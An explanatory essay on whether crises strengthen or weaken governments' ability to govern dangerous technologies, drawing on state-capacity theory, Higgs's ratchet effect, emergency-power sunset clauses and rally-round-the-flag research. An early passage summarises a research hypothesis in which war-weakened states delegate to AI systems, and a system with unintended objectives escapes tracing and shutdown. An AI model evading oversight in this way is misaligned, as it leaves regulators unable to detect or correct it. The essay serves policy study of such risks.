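# Whether crises expand or erode a state's capacity to govern dangerous technology

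## What state capacity is, and why crises might change it

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides. Political scientists use the term to explain why some countries collect taxes, keep order and run public services while others with similar laws do not. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because every plan for controlling a dangerous technology depends on a government that can carry it out, possibly during or soon after a crisis. A crisis here means a sudden event that causes or threatens serious harm and forces a government to respond. This includes wars, epidemics, financial crashes and industrial accidents, but only those that society survives.

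People who study catastrophic risk from AI disagree about how crises affect governments. According to the erosion argument, a shock far too small to destroy a society could still weaken the institutions that would have to notice and correct AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. Those institutions would then miss a later failure that a healthy government would have caught. According to the reform argument, shocks usually strengthen oversight, because a disaster exposes a neglected danger and leads to new laws and agencies.

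*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) develops the erosion argument for smaller wars, such as civil and proxy wars. A long war diverts money, staff and political attention. Governments short of people may then give AI systems administrative, intelligence and command work, along with sensitive information and freedom to act without approval. If one of those systems has objectives its operators never intended, regulators may get no reliable information from the conflict zone, may be unable to trace a failure to the AI, and may find that nobody has the jurisdiction or safe access to shut it down. The paper calls this the most speculative of its three hypotheses and does not quantify it. It also says the hypothesis might be wrong, because leaders at war may prefer slow, reliable systems when mistakes are so damaging, and because AI could improve record-keeping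 and coordination in a weak administration.

Other versions don't require a war. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes many smaller AI-driven disruptions that weaken political and economic institutions until a modest further shock causes collapse. In *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (2025), Cotton-Barratt and Douglas describe the feedback involved, in which a threat grows by reducing people's capacity to respond to it. They suggest this may explain why people wouldn't simply stop something once it got bad enough. Their examples come from HIV, cults and organised crime, and they say they have no tight argument that most existential risks follow the pattern.

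The reform argument reflects a common view among scholars of regulation that new statutes follow crises, as Carpenter and Sin observed in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007). Writers on AI draw on the same history. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) cites thalidomide, a drug that left more than 10,000 babies with severe physical abnormalities, after which the United States required rigorous clinical trials of new medicines. Nuclear weapons fit the argument less well. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) recounts that between 1944 and 1951, because of the atomic bomb, plans for nations to surrender the technology to an international organisation received a serious hearing. Those plans would have looked naive in ordinary times. The shock made governments willing to discuss them, but the plans failed and control of the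 bomb did not change.

Until the AI incidents of 2026, neither side had much evidence from AI itself, and most of the evidence still comes from older crises. Interpreting it requires some care about what "capacity" means.

### Five components

The political scientist Ben Ansell has complained that researchers do not use the concept of state capacity consistently or clearly, according to *State capacity*, a post on the political science blog Broadstreet. For governing a technology, it helps to split capacity into legal authority, expertise, resources, independence and legitimacy. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell to Americans, shows why an agency needs all five.

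Legal authority means the powers that the law gives a government body, such as the power to inspect, order, fine or forbid. In 1937 the FDA could police claims about what food and drugs contained, but a company needed no approval to put a new drug on the market. Even the agency's right to inspect factories was unclear, according to *Part II* of the FDA's official history. *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, in The Scientist, recounts that 71 adults and 34 children died that autumn after taking a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide.

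However broad its powers, a drug agency also needs expertise, meaning the staff, knowledge and access to information that let a body judge a technology for itself. If nobody at the agency can read a toxicology study, it has to take the manufacturer's word, and its approval certifies only that a company has filed its papers. The agency needs enough resources as well, because with three excellent toxicologists and four hundred applications, it must either approve most of them without proper review or keep useful medicines from patients for years.

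Independence is the freedom to decide based on the evidence even when an industry or a minister wants a different answer. Officials without it may approve a drug they know is unsafe. Legitimacy is acceptance by the public and the regulated firms that the agency has the right to decide. Without it, doctors ignore warnings, patients buy drugs abroad, and companies fight every order in court, leaving staff little time for other work. Agencies can build legitimacy as well as lose it. Political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, the subject of Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, documents how the agency's officials exploited opportunities to widen their influence over drug companies and the medical profession.

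Lacking any one component of capacity can disable an agency, so strength in one may not make up for weakness in another. A crisis that doubles a regulator's powers but halves its competent staff may leave it no better at its job. Those who say crises erode capacity and those who say crises bring reform can therefore both be right about the same event, if one side is looking at statutes and the other at the staff who apply them.

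### Despotic and infrastructural power

*The autonomous power of the state*, by the sociologist Michael Mann (1984), draws a distinction that explains how this can happen to a whole state. "Despotic power" is the range of actions that rulers may take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. "Infrastructural power" is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across its territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with the Red Queen, who could have anyone at hand beheaded but was little danger to subjects out of her sight. A modern democracy has little despotic power and a great deal of infrastructural power. Its leaders cannot kill an opponent or seize a fortune on a whim, but its officials can tax nearly everyone's income at source, which no state could do before about 1850.

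Crossing the two kinds of power gives Mann four types of state:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | Feudal (medieval European kingdoms) | Bureaucratic (capitalist democracies) |
| High despotic power | Imperial (ancient Rome) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union) |

Mann qualifies his description of the authoritarian cell. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some infrastructural reach in exchange for their despotic powers, and neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain, whose government had little despotic power but could count on participation. Mann makes the point in passing and offers no figures for it, but it runs against the common assumption that a government with fewer limits on its authority can get more done.

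A crisis can increase a state's despotic power without increasing its infrastructural power, because a government can issue an order faster than it can carry it out. A cabinet can suspend a law or claim control of a company's computers within a day of an attack. Carrying out the order takes inspectors, records, working communications and people willing to comply, and the emergency may be using up all of these. Using the new power can also give firms that once shared information freely a reason to hide it from a government that might confiscate what it finds. New legal authority need not be despotic in Mann's sense. If a legislature debates a bill with the affected groups and then grants inspection rights to an agency that has inspectors, the state gains infrastructural power without gaining despotic power.

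A president could ban the training of AI models above a certain size in one sentence, but enforcing the ban would be much harder. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that governments would need to gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track where new chips go, and equip the hardware with monitoring that distinguishes permitted from prohibited training. Rival states would have to be able to verify all of this. Barnett thinks a war between the United States and China would make the necessary diplomacy infeasible and add to the pressure on each side to build more advanced AI. But Barnett also thinks that leaders who would refuse intrusive inspections today might accept them if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe.

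Mann also argues that despotic power grows when groups in society give the state a task, such as defence, because central organisation is useful, and later find that they cannot control what they have set up. The economic historian Robert Higgs's ratchet effect is a similar claim, that government power grows in a crisis and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back. Mann does not treat this loss of control as automatic, and cites the anthropologist Pierre Clastres on the great precautions that early societies took to stop their war leaders from becoming permanent oppressors.

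### How researchers measure capacity

Researchers can't observe state capacity directly, so they measure things that should go with it. Statutes are the easiest to count and are a good record of legal authority, but they don't measure enforcement. Budgets show resources, but a budget that jumps after a disaster may go mostly to rebuilding and compensation rather than to preventing the next one. Staff numbers come closer to measuring expertise, but they count a new recruit the same as a specialist with twenty years' experience, so an agency can grow while it gets worse at its work. Surveys of public trust bear on legitimacy, but they usually cover the government as a whole, and the answers mix opinions of current leaders with opinions of institutions. They also don't measure whether firms accept a regulator. Independence is even harder to measure, because it may become visible only when somebody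 powerful wants a different decision.

The most ambitious measures combine many indicators into one score. Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021), use a Bayesian latent variable model, which estimates an unobserved quantity from patterns across several observed ones. Their dataset's documentation, *The State Capacity Dataset*, lists 21 indicators. QoG's data catalogue entry, *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index*, identifies the three dimensions behind them as extractive capacity (raising revenue), coercive capacity (keeping order) and administrative capacity (running policy). Our World in Data's *State capacity index* (2023) republishes the scores, which cover 177 countries from 1960 to 2015.

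That makes the index valuable for comparing countries over decades but fairly poor for this question. It stops before the Covid-19 pandemic and today's AI. It also scores whole countries, so it can't show when a country has an excellent tax office but a hopeless technology regulator. Hanson and Sigman also expect their three dimensions to support one another. A single number summarises a state well when they do, but it may barely change if a crisis raises one dimension and lowers another.

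Some researchers instead infer state capacity from outcomes. In *The Lay of the Land* (2020), Brambor and colleagues describe a prominent measure based partly on low violent crime, as a sign of coercive capability, and high vaccination rates, as a sign of administrative capability. This is a serious flaw for studying crises, because a crisis changes such outcomes directly. Vaccination rates may fall in a war even if the health ministry is just as competent as before. Brambor and colleagues prefer to distinguish the resources that contribute to capacity, and they separately measure one of them, the state's ability to gather information.

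### Two traps in the evidence

Even with a perfect measure, researchers could still choose the wrong cases. If they study only disasters that led to reform, they can't tell how often disasters do so. People remember the disasters that produced reform, partly because the resulting statute or agency survives. Political scientists call a sudden, harmful event that puts a problem on the political agenda a focusing event, and many harmful events never become one. In *Recalibrating risk*, the closing chapter of a book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) say they chose cases in which regulatory change typically did follow, because they wanted to know how it happens. They also give counterexamples. Mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy perhaps produced no significant regulatory change, while the US Acid Rain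 Program of 1990 arrived without a preceding crisis.

The erosion argument also has a selection problem. Kempkey and colleagues find their mechanism most plausible in fragile states that have been at war for years, and those states are limited evidence of how a month-long crisis would affect a rich country.

The remedy is to start from the shocks and count what followed. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) does this for natural hazards in 85 countries. It compares the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses in each country from 2007 to 2011 with that country's long-run average. It then checks whether governments' scores for disaster policy, on a five-point scale covering 22 activities, rose between that period and 2011 to 2015. Countries with unusually bad years did not improve more than the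 others, and the correlation between exposure and improvement was very weak and slightly negative. Chile and Japan both suffered losses far above their 30-year averages, but Chile reported the second-largest improvement of any country, while Japan, which had the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, reported none.

This is strong evidence that harm does not automatically lead to reform, but it has limits. Governments graded their own policies, and the grades don't measure whether those policies made anyone safer. Every country in the sample had some disaster, so the study can only compare heavier exposure with lighter. Accidents with a technology may also have different effects from earthquakes, which have no manufacturer for a legislature to regulate.

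The same figures also show how timing can mislead. Of the 85 countries, 63 reported better policy in the later period, regardless of how badly disasters had hit them, under an international framework that dated from 2005. Anyone who compared a badly hit country before and after its disaster would probably have found progress and been tempted to credit the disaster.

American drug law presents the same difficulty. Senator Royal Copeland introduced the original bill for the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 in 1933, four years before the elixir poisonings that are usually credited with producing the law. Cavers writes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that over the five years after the bill was introduced there was "seldom reason to doubt" that some new law would pass. Its supporters were fighting to keep the provisions they thought essential, which opponents wanted to strip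 out. The FDA's history of the changes reformers sought lists food standards, false therapeutic claims, cosmetics, factory inspections and advertising, among other things, but not approval of drugs before sale. The 105 deaths may therefore have had less effect on whether Congress passed a law than on what the law contained, including premarket approval, the one power whose absence had let the elixir onto the market.

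## How emergency powers and budgets outlast the emergency

Congress intended the drug law of 1938 to last, but governments present most crisis measures as temporary, such as a wartime tax or control of the railways until the fighting ends. Higgs argues in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that such measures tend to outlast the crisis in part, and that what remains explains much of how the American federal government grew from the fairly minimal state of 1900 into one that touches almost every part of economic life. The growth came mostly in a few bursts, during the two world wars and the Great Depression, and Higgs thinks no rival explanation fits that timing as well.

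### The five stages

Higgs divides each episode into five stages. Before the crisis, in a stage of normality, government grows at a steady rate for reasons unrelated to emergencies. The crisis then sets off rapid expansion. In the next stage, maturity, government stays at its enlarged size while the emergency continues. Retrenchment begins when the emergency ends, as controls lapse, troops go home and spending falls. Growth then resumes at about its old rate, but from a higher starting point.

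An episode counts as a ratchet only if it leaves government bigger than it would have been without the crisis. Government will often be bigger after a five-year war than before it simply because it was already growing. Higgs therefore compares its size after retrenchment with the size the old trend would have produced by that date, and requires the gap to last. If the actual and projected sizes later meet, Higgs accepts that the whole episode was transitory, however large the expansion.

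A government at war could get more soldiers and weapons by raising taxes, buying the weapons and offering whatever wage attracted enough recruits. Its budget would grow, but it would need no new kind of authority. Twentieth-century governments instead drafted men, fixed prices and decided which factories could have raw materials. Higgs argues that people see what a policy costs when taxes fund it, and that support falls as the visible cost rises. Conscription moves part of the cost from taxpayers to conscripts, who are paid less than it would have taken to recruit them, and their loss appears in no budget. The public also wants fast action in an emergency and has less patience for debate, so officials can follow their own preferences more freely than usual.

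Defenders of wartime controls reply that markets move too slowly for a great mobilisation. Higgs answers that the men and materials must have existed, since the controls delivered them, so the issue is what it would have cost to obtain them by consent. Higgs concedes that this might have been more than any government could raise in taxes. If so, some compulsion was unavoidable, and governments would have used it even if they had no wish to hide the cost.

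### Why retrenchment stops short

Emergency programmes acquire defenders, including staff who want to keep their jobs and beneficiaries, who notice the loss of a programme more than taxpayers notice its cost. The US Food Administration, which managed food supplies in the First World War, led farmers to believe the government could prop up their incomes in peacetime too. Officials also know more about their own programmes than anyone else, which gives them a great advantage when legislators ask whether the country still needs those programmes.

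Mercatus Center's *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* attributes the ratchet to opportunists inside and outside government, who play different roles at each stage. Novak (2025), in *Endogenous Ratcheting*, similarly argues that people who gained a privilege during a crisis defend it with moral arguments as well as lobbying, and that the combination helps entrench it. Novak's paper offers a more detailed theory of how individuals produce the ratchet, not a further statistical test.

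Higgs doubts that lobbying is enough to explain why emergency powers last, because judges and legislators change their minds as well. In 1916 Congress averted a national rail strike by passing the Adamson Act, which in effect raised railway workers' wages. The Supreme Court upheld the law the following year by five votes to four. In 1934 the Court relied on that precedent when it let Minnesota suspend mortgage foreclosures during the Depression, so a decision about a threatened strike made it easier for a state to interfere with a completely different kind of private contract.

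Statutes can also outlast the emergency they were written for. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 let the president control dealings in gold and foreign exchange, as part of financing the war. In March 1933, with the country at peace, Franklin Roosevelt used it to close the banks, the first of several steps that took the United States off the gold standard.

Higgs puts the most weight on changed beliefs. People who lived through wartime controls saw the government ration rubber without cancelling elections or restricting worship, so warnings that one control would lead to tyranny lost credibility. Officials got better at running the controls, but nobody learned how a market would have coped. When the next crisis arrived, controls were a familiar option, and some of the people in charge had run them before.

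Beliefs are hard to observe, and Higgs admits that ideology tends to be the label for whatever economic interest fails to explain. This is a weakness, because many other factors could account for what is left unexplained. Higgs proposes archival work as a remedy. For example, if experience of wartime gold controls made the policy of 1933 acceptable, its supporters should have mentioned that experience in their letters and speeches.

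An older theory relies less on ideology and is easier to test. In 1961 the economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman noticed that British government spending looked like a series of plateaus separated by wartime peaks, and they proposed a "displacement effect" to explain it. In peacetime, governments spend less than they would like because people will tolerate only so much tax. War raises that limit, and people remain used to the higher taxes after it ends, so the government can pay for programmes it already wanted. In this theory a crisis mainly adds resources, rather than legal authority as in Higgs's.

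### A ratchet or a bulge?

A hypothetical country shows how easy it is to mistake one spending pattern for another. Its government spends 25% of GDP in year 0, and without a crisis that share would rise by half a percentage point a year. A crisis pushes spending to 45% in year 2 and is over by year 5. The table gives spending as a percentage of GDP under several possible outcomes.

| | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 20 |
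|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 25 | 26 | 27.5 | 35 |
| Temporary bulge | 25 | 45 | 27.5 | 35 |
| Slow return | 25 | 45 | 32.5 | 35 |
| True ratchet | 25 | 45 | 32.5 | 40 |
| Faster trend | 25 | 45 | 27.5 | 40 |

After the temporary bulge, spending in year 5 is 2.5 points higher than before the crisis. A before-and-after comparison would count that as a ratchet, even though the crisis had no lasting effect. In the slow return, spending is five points above the old trend in year 5, and the effect is not clearly temporary until year 20. The true ratchet and the faster trend finish at the same level. They differ only in the years between, when the ratchet adds a fixed five points and the faster trend adds a little more each year.

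All of these judgments depend on the "no crisis" row, which nobody ever observes. Higgs raises the possibility that peacetime growth would have faded without crises to sustain it. Several scholars have argued, for instance, that wartime tax rates prepared citizens for the taxes that later paid for the welfare state. If the no-crisis figure for year 20 were really 30, even the "temporary bulge" would conceal a permanent effect of five points. A statistician who extends the old trend forward assumes that growth would have continued at the same pace without the crisis.

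### Tests on spending

The economist Randall Holcombe examined US federal spending since 1800, which appeared to ratchet up after the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression. After he allowed for war-related spending and for the tendency of each year's figure to resemble the last, only the First World War and the Depression still stood out clearly. Both were closely tied to a large change in the underlying growth rate early in the twentieth century, which resembles the "faster trend" row more than the "true ratchet" row. Holcombe concluded that the better question was why government grew so much faster in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth. A defender of Higgs could answer that crises helped to change the trend, but that claim needs separate evidence.

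Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure*, studied Sweden from 1800 to 2006 and the United Kingdom from 1830 to 2006. They looked for displacement, meaning sharp rises in spending that later falls do not cancel, by plotting government spending as a share of GDP against its previous peak. They found displacement in Britain after the First World War, and Swedish spending also did not return to its prewar level. After the Second World War, Britain shows displacement only if one ignores the existing trend, and in Sweden the rapid growth of spending in the 1950s and 1960s hides any sign of it. Economic crises pushed Swedish spending to peaks in 1982 and 1993, but it fell after both.

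Earlier wars had even less lasting effect on government spending. Swedish spending dropped sharply around 1810, after the wars with France and Russia, and British spending dropped after the Crimean War. In both countries the government's share of GDP was lower in the 1910s than in the first half of the nineteenth century. Higgs accepts that nineteenth-century emergencies did not produce a ratchet as later ones did, and thinks the necessary beliefs about government took hold in the United States only around 1900. So even on Higgs's account, the ratchet depends on what people think government is for, which could change again.

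Durevall and Henrekson also ran a regression to test a different version of the theory, in which spending's share of GDP rises more in bad years than it falls in good ones. They found some signs of this in both countries between the world wars, but the result was statistically significant only in Britain and rested on few observations. After 1948 British spending did respond unevenly, enough to account for nearly ten percentage points of its growth up to 1984, but this was because it rose fast in good years, which the theory does not predict. They conclude that the ratchet is not a general cause of growth in government spending. Their graphs matter more for Higgs's theory than the regression does, because an ordinary recession does not bring conscription or rationing.

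Other studies offer more support for the recession version. Hercowitz and Strawczynski's *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending* (2004) estimates a long-run ratchet of about 2% of GDP in OECD countries. Goff's study of the United States from 1889 to 1995 found that shocks to government spending faded very slowly, especially after 1930. Durevall and Henrekson object that slow fading alone cannot make a government grow, because downward shocks would fade slowly too. For government to grow, upward shocks would also have to be larger or more frequent than downward ones.

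### Sweden's large state

In *Does Technology Drive the Growth of Government?*, Cowen (2021) argues that big government became possible only when late nineteenth-century technology let large organisations communicate and coordinate. Without railways, telephones or cars, a government might still be a petty tyranny, but it could hardly run a modern administrative state. In extracts on Econlib (2012), Cowen cites Sweden as evidence against the theory that crises drive the growth of government. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet it built one of the largest governments in the rich world.

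The objection persuaded the economist Bryan Caplan, who had believed Higgs for more than a decade, but the budget figures later made him reconsider. He reported on Econlib (2014) that the Second World War raised the Swedish government's share of national output by about 25 percentage points, compared with 35 in the United States. Sweden went through the crisis even though it stayed out of the fighting. Cowen replied in the comments that Swedish spending afterwards returned to its long-run trend, so the war had changed nothing. Caplan answered that the trend became steeper in the 1930s and that the post-war retrenchment was only partial. They disagreed about what counts as a case without a crisis.

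Higgs's encyclopedia entry *Government Growth* gives government spending as a percentage of GDP, and these figures help to show how much the objection proves.

| | 1913 | 1920 | 1937 | 1960 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 10.4 | 10.9 | 16.5 | 31.0 | 60.1 |
| United Kingdom | 12.7 | 26.2 | 30.0 | 32.2 | 43.0 |
| France | 17.0 | 27.6 | 29.0 | 34.6 | 46.1 |
| United States | 7.5 | 12.1 | 19.7 | 27.0 | 31.4 |

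Between 1913 and 1920 the British spending share doubled while the Swedish share hardly moved, which fits the idea of a wartime ratchet. By 1960, however, Sweden had almost caught up with Britain, and over the next 20 years of peace its share rose another 29 points, putting it far ahead of all three countries that had fought. Wars probably made some of the growth in spending happen sooner, but a country could clearly reach the same level without fighting one.

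Higgs replies that the theory was never supposed to explain every country, and that a cause can be real without being necessary. He also argues, in History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (2008), that economists have tested the wrong thing. Government also has scope, the number of matters it tries to control, and power, its ability to use coercion effectively, and neither has to follow spending. The Social Security Act of 1935 immediately widened what the federal government did, but according to Higgs it took two decades to have a major effect on federal spending.

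This reply is fair, and spending is a poor measure of whether a state can control a technology. But it also makes the theory harder to refute, because scope and power are hard to quantify. A few cross-country studies have tried anyway. *War and the growth of government* (O'Reilly and Powell, 2015) examined all wars from 1965 to 2010 and found that they permanently widened the scope of regulation but had no systematic effect on the size of government. That is close to what Higgs would predict. It also counts against the economist Mancur Olson's suggestion that wars can break up entrenched interest groups and make room for freer markets.

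The evidence on economic crises is more mixed. *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets* (Bjørnskov and Rode, 2019) covers 69 countries from 1975 to 2015. Growth crises led to larger increases in government size and regulation under left-wing governments. Some of these policies tended to become permanent whichever side governed next, although countries sometimes shrank the state.

*Crises and Government* (Bologna and Young, 2014) used data on banking, debt and other economic crises in 70 countries from 1966 to 2010, and measured changes over five and ten years. It associated banking crises with smaller government and foreign debt crises with larger government. The journal version (2016) reports generally insignificant effects, except that inflation and currency crises were followed by less regulation. A later chapter with the same title (2018) links currency crises to bigger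 government. The results change too much between versions of the study to support a confident claim in either direction.

One finding is the same in the 2014 and 2016 versions. Over 40 years, countries that spent more time in crisis had weaker legal systems and property rights. The causation may run the other way, since countries with bad courts probably have more financial crises. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a state that has lived through many emergencies must be stronger.

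### Laws that stay in force

Legislatures vote on most budgets every year, but a statute stays in force until they repeal it. Repeal takes time and a majority, and a legislator who proposes it risks blame if another attack follows. This difference alone would make legal powers last longer than spending.

The United States has tried to make declared emergencies expire by default. In 1973 a Senate committee reported that four were still in effect, including the one Roosevelt declared during the banking crisis of 1933, and that together they gave the president access to some 470 special powers. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Congress is also supposed to consider every six months whether to end it.

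In practice, presidents renew emergencies and Congress seldom reviews them. Dozens are now in force, most of them as the legal basis for sanctions against foreigners. Jimmy Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis, and his successors have renewed it ever since. The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that kind of vote unconstitutional. Congress must now pass a resolution that the president can veto, as Donald Trump did twice in 2019 after Congress voted to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border. But in 2023 Joe Biden signed a resolution that ended the Covid-19 emergency.

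A sunset clause gives a law an expiry date, so the powers it grants end unless the legislature renews them. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and attached such a clause to 16 of its surveillance provisions. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It kept an expiry date for the other two, including section 215, which allowed investigators to demand business records.

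Congress extended section 215 several times. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency was using it to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned of this in 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor. In 2015 the approaching expiry date forced Congress to act, and it ended the bulk collection. Section 215 lapsed in March 2020, and Congress did not renew it. The sunset clause therefore eventually worked, but only after nearly two decades and a leak. For much of that time, legislators were voting on a power whose main use was secret from the public and unclear to some of them.

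British experience is just as mixed. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in 1974 and kept it in force in successive versions until the permanent Terrorism Act 2000 replaced it. But most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act 2020 expired in March 2022 under the Act's two-year limit. Higgs's argument about hidden costs may partly explain the difference. Pandemic restrictions burdened nearly everyone every day, while most people never encounter a counter-terrorism power. Two laws are too few to establish this explanation, but it also fits the American cases, since few voters feel burdened by sanctions or secret data collection.

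### Which powers last, and whether expertise comes with them

Emergency staff are among the easiest things to cut. In 1939, according to FEE, a free-market foundation, the US government had about 1.3 million regular civilian and military employees and 3.3 million more on emergency work relief. The main relief programmes closed during the war, when the unemployed found other work, but the Depression's regulatory laws and bodies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission remained. Together with O'Reilly and Powell's result, this suggests that legal authority outlasts a crisis more reliably than spending or staff, and that powers last most easily when few voters notice what they cost.

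Expertise sometimes survives as well. The Second World War turned the American income tax from a tax on the better-off into one that most workers paid, and from 1943 employers deducted it from wages. This system outlasted the war and increased what Mann calls infrastructural power, because it let the state collect money it could not have reached before. In a discussion published by History News Network, Higgs describes the lawyers and academics who served in wartime Washington. They returned to their old jobs with contacts and a taste for government, and some directed American foreign policy for decades. Higgs regards this as a legacy that spending data would not show.

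People learn the work that a crisis gives them, such as allocating rubber during the war. Analysts who use surveillance powers learn to follow people and communications. That experience might help them catch someone misusing an AI model, but it would not teach them to judge whether the model itself was safe.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious case in which a crisis gave a government technical knowledge of a dangerous technology. *The Nuclear Ratchet*, by Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall, applies Higgs's stages to the American arsenal. The arsenal grew out of the Second World War and then the Cold War, and the government began to reduce it in the mid-1960s. Coyne and Hall treat ideology as one of the constraints on the arsenal. The government acquired experts because it had to employ them to build the bomb. A government that only gains power over technology built by private companies has to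 recruit experts deliberately, in competition with those companies.

Roosevelt's closure of the banks shows the difference between an emergency power and the skill to use it. He shut every bank in the country by proclamation, using authority left over from 1917. To reopen them safely, the government had to decide which were sound, and it relied heavily on bank examiners, whom it had employed since the 1860s. If the government ordered a halt to the training of frontier AI, it would likewise need people who could tell which systems were safe when developers asked to restart.

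## How a shared threat unites a country, and for how long

A government with emergency powers and skilled staff still needs people's cooperation, and danger seems to make people more willing to cooperate. Support for leaders and institutions often jumps when a country comes under attack, which political scientists call the rally effect. Some historians and economists go further and argue that centuries of danger from neighbours explain why strong states exist. Polls can measure a rally over weeks and months, but the effect on the state takes generations, and the evidence for it is less direct.

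### The rally effect

The political scientist John Mueller introduced the phrase "rally round the flag" in 1970, in a study of American presidents' approval ratings. Approval tended to fall over a president's time in office, but it rose temporarily during foreign crises. Mueller counted an event as a rally point only if it was international, involved the United States and especially the president directly, and was specific, dramatic and sharply focused. These conditions exclude strikes and riots, which tend to set Americans against one another, and a gradual worsening of relations with another country, which has no single moment that would prompt people to change their minds.

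The public seemed to react to good and bad news in much the same way. Mueller's list of events included the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 as well as successful landings in Korea, along with technological surprises such as the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957. Richard Brody later extended the record through the Reagan years. *Anatomy of a Rally Effect* (Hetherington and Nelson, 2003) recounts his finding that approval was as likely to fall as to rise after summits and developments in wars already under way. By contrast, rallies followed more than three-quarters of 45 sudden interventions, major diplomatic moves and technological surprises.

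One explanation is patriotism. Americans see the president as a symbol of the nation, so in a crisis they support the president to support the country. Brody and Catherine Shapiro proposed a different explanation. Just after a surprise, the White House has most of the information, so opposition politicians say nothing or offer cautious support, and journalists have no criticism to report. Voters who follow the news hear only that the president is doing well, and some come to agree.

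Part of Brody's evidence was that Lyndon Johnson's approval rating did not rise after North Korea seized the USS Pueblo in 1968, but Gerald Ford's did after Cambodia seized the Mayaguez in 1975. Brody argued that if patriotism caused rallies, there should have been one both times. Hetherington and Nelson reply that Ford sent Marines to rescue the Mayaguez while Johnson let the Pueblo remain captive, so only Ford gave patriots something to cheer. They also suspect that Brody has cause and effect reversed, and that politicians keep quiet because they expect a public that has already rallied to turn on them if they criticise the president. When John Connally, a Republican presidential candidate, criticised Jimmy Carter the day after Iranians took American hostages in 1979, the public reaction was so hostile that Connally reversed himself and called for unity.

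Hetherington and Nelson conclude that patriotism starts a rally and the opposition's silence prolongs it. This fits their examples, but there are only a few, and the two causes are hard to separate when politicians are trying to guess what voters feel. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Brody also expected researchers to find that both had played a part.

The size of a rally also depends on how many people don't already approve of the leader, so a very popular leader may get only a small rally from an enormous shock. Roosevelt's approval rose by only 12 points after Pearl Harbor, about a third of George W. Bush's rise after 11 September, as Baum notes in *The Constituent Foundations of the Rally-Round-the-Flag Phenomenon* (2002). Baum argues that most converts come from the opposition party and from independents, because the president's own supporters already approve. This fits the polls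 of 2001 well. Between August and late September, approval of Bush rose 9 points among Republicans, 38 among independents and 56 among Democrats.

### How large rallies are and how long they last

Most rallies in support for a president are tiny. Bradley Lian and John Oneal examined 102 American uses of military force between 1950 and 1984 and found that the average change in the president's approval was zero. Even the most prominent operations raised approval by only two or three points. The famous rallies are exceptions, and Hetherington and Nelson compare three of them. "Trust" here means the share of Americans who said they trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time.

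| | Approval of the president | Approval afterwards | Trust in government | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Up about 13 points | Near its old level in six to eight months | No regular polls | No regular polls |
| Gulf War, 1991 | From 61% to about 90% | Near its old level in six to eight months | From under 30% to nearly 50% | Old level within seven months |
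| 11 September 2001 | From 51% to 90% | 68% after 14 months | From 30% to 64% | About 36% after ten months |

Trust in the government more than doubled in September 2001, even though the intelligence agencies had just failed badly. But it fell much faster than approval of Bush, and an ABC News poll from January 2002 suggests why. In that poll, 69% said they trusted the government to handle national security and the war on terrorism, but only 38% said they trusted it on matters such as the economy, health care and education. Americans were judging the government by its response to the attacks, and their general opinion of it had not improved much. As other subjects returned to the news, they went back to judging it as before.

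The extra trust from a rally goes to whoever is fighting the threat and lasts only while people are thinking about it, which limits how much a regulator can gain. An agency that checks AI models would benefit if the public saw it as part of that fight, but a tax office or a drug regulator probably would not.

### Rallies without an attacker

Covid-19 showed that people can rally around their government without a human enemy. Damien Bol, Marco Giani, André Blais and Peter Loewen were running an online survey in Western Europe in March and April 2020, as governments were imposing lockdowns. They compared people who answered just before their country's lockdown began with those who answered just after. If the date people answered was close to random, the two groups should have differed only in whether the lockdown had started. Those who answered afterwards were more likely to say they would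 vote for the party of the prime minister or president. They also trusted the government more and were more satisfied with democracy, but their left-right political views were no different.

The weakness of this design is that infections were rising at the same time. Dominik Schraff used a Dutch household survey to separate the effect of the lockdown from that of rising infections. The lockdown's apparent effect vanished once Schraff allowed for the trend already under way. Trust had risen with the number of cases, so the Dutch may have rallied because they were frightened, regardless of what they thought of the lockdown.

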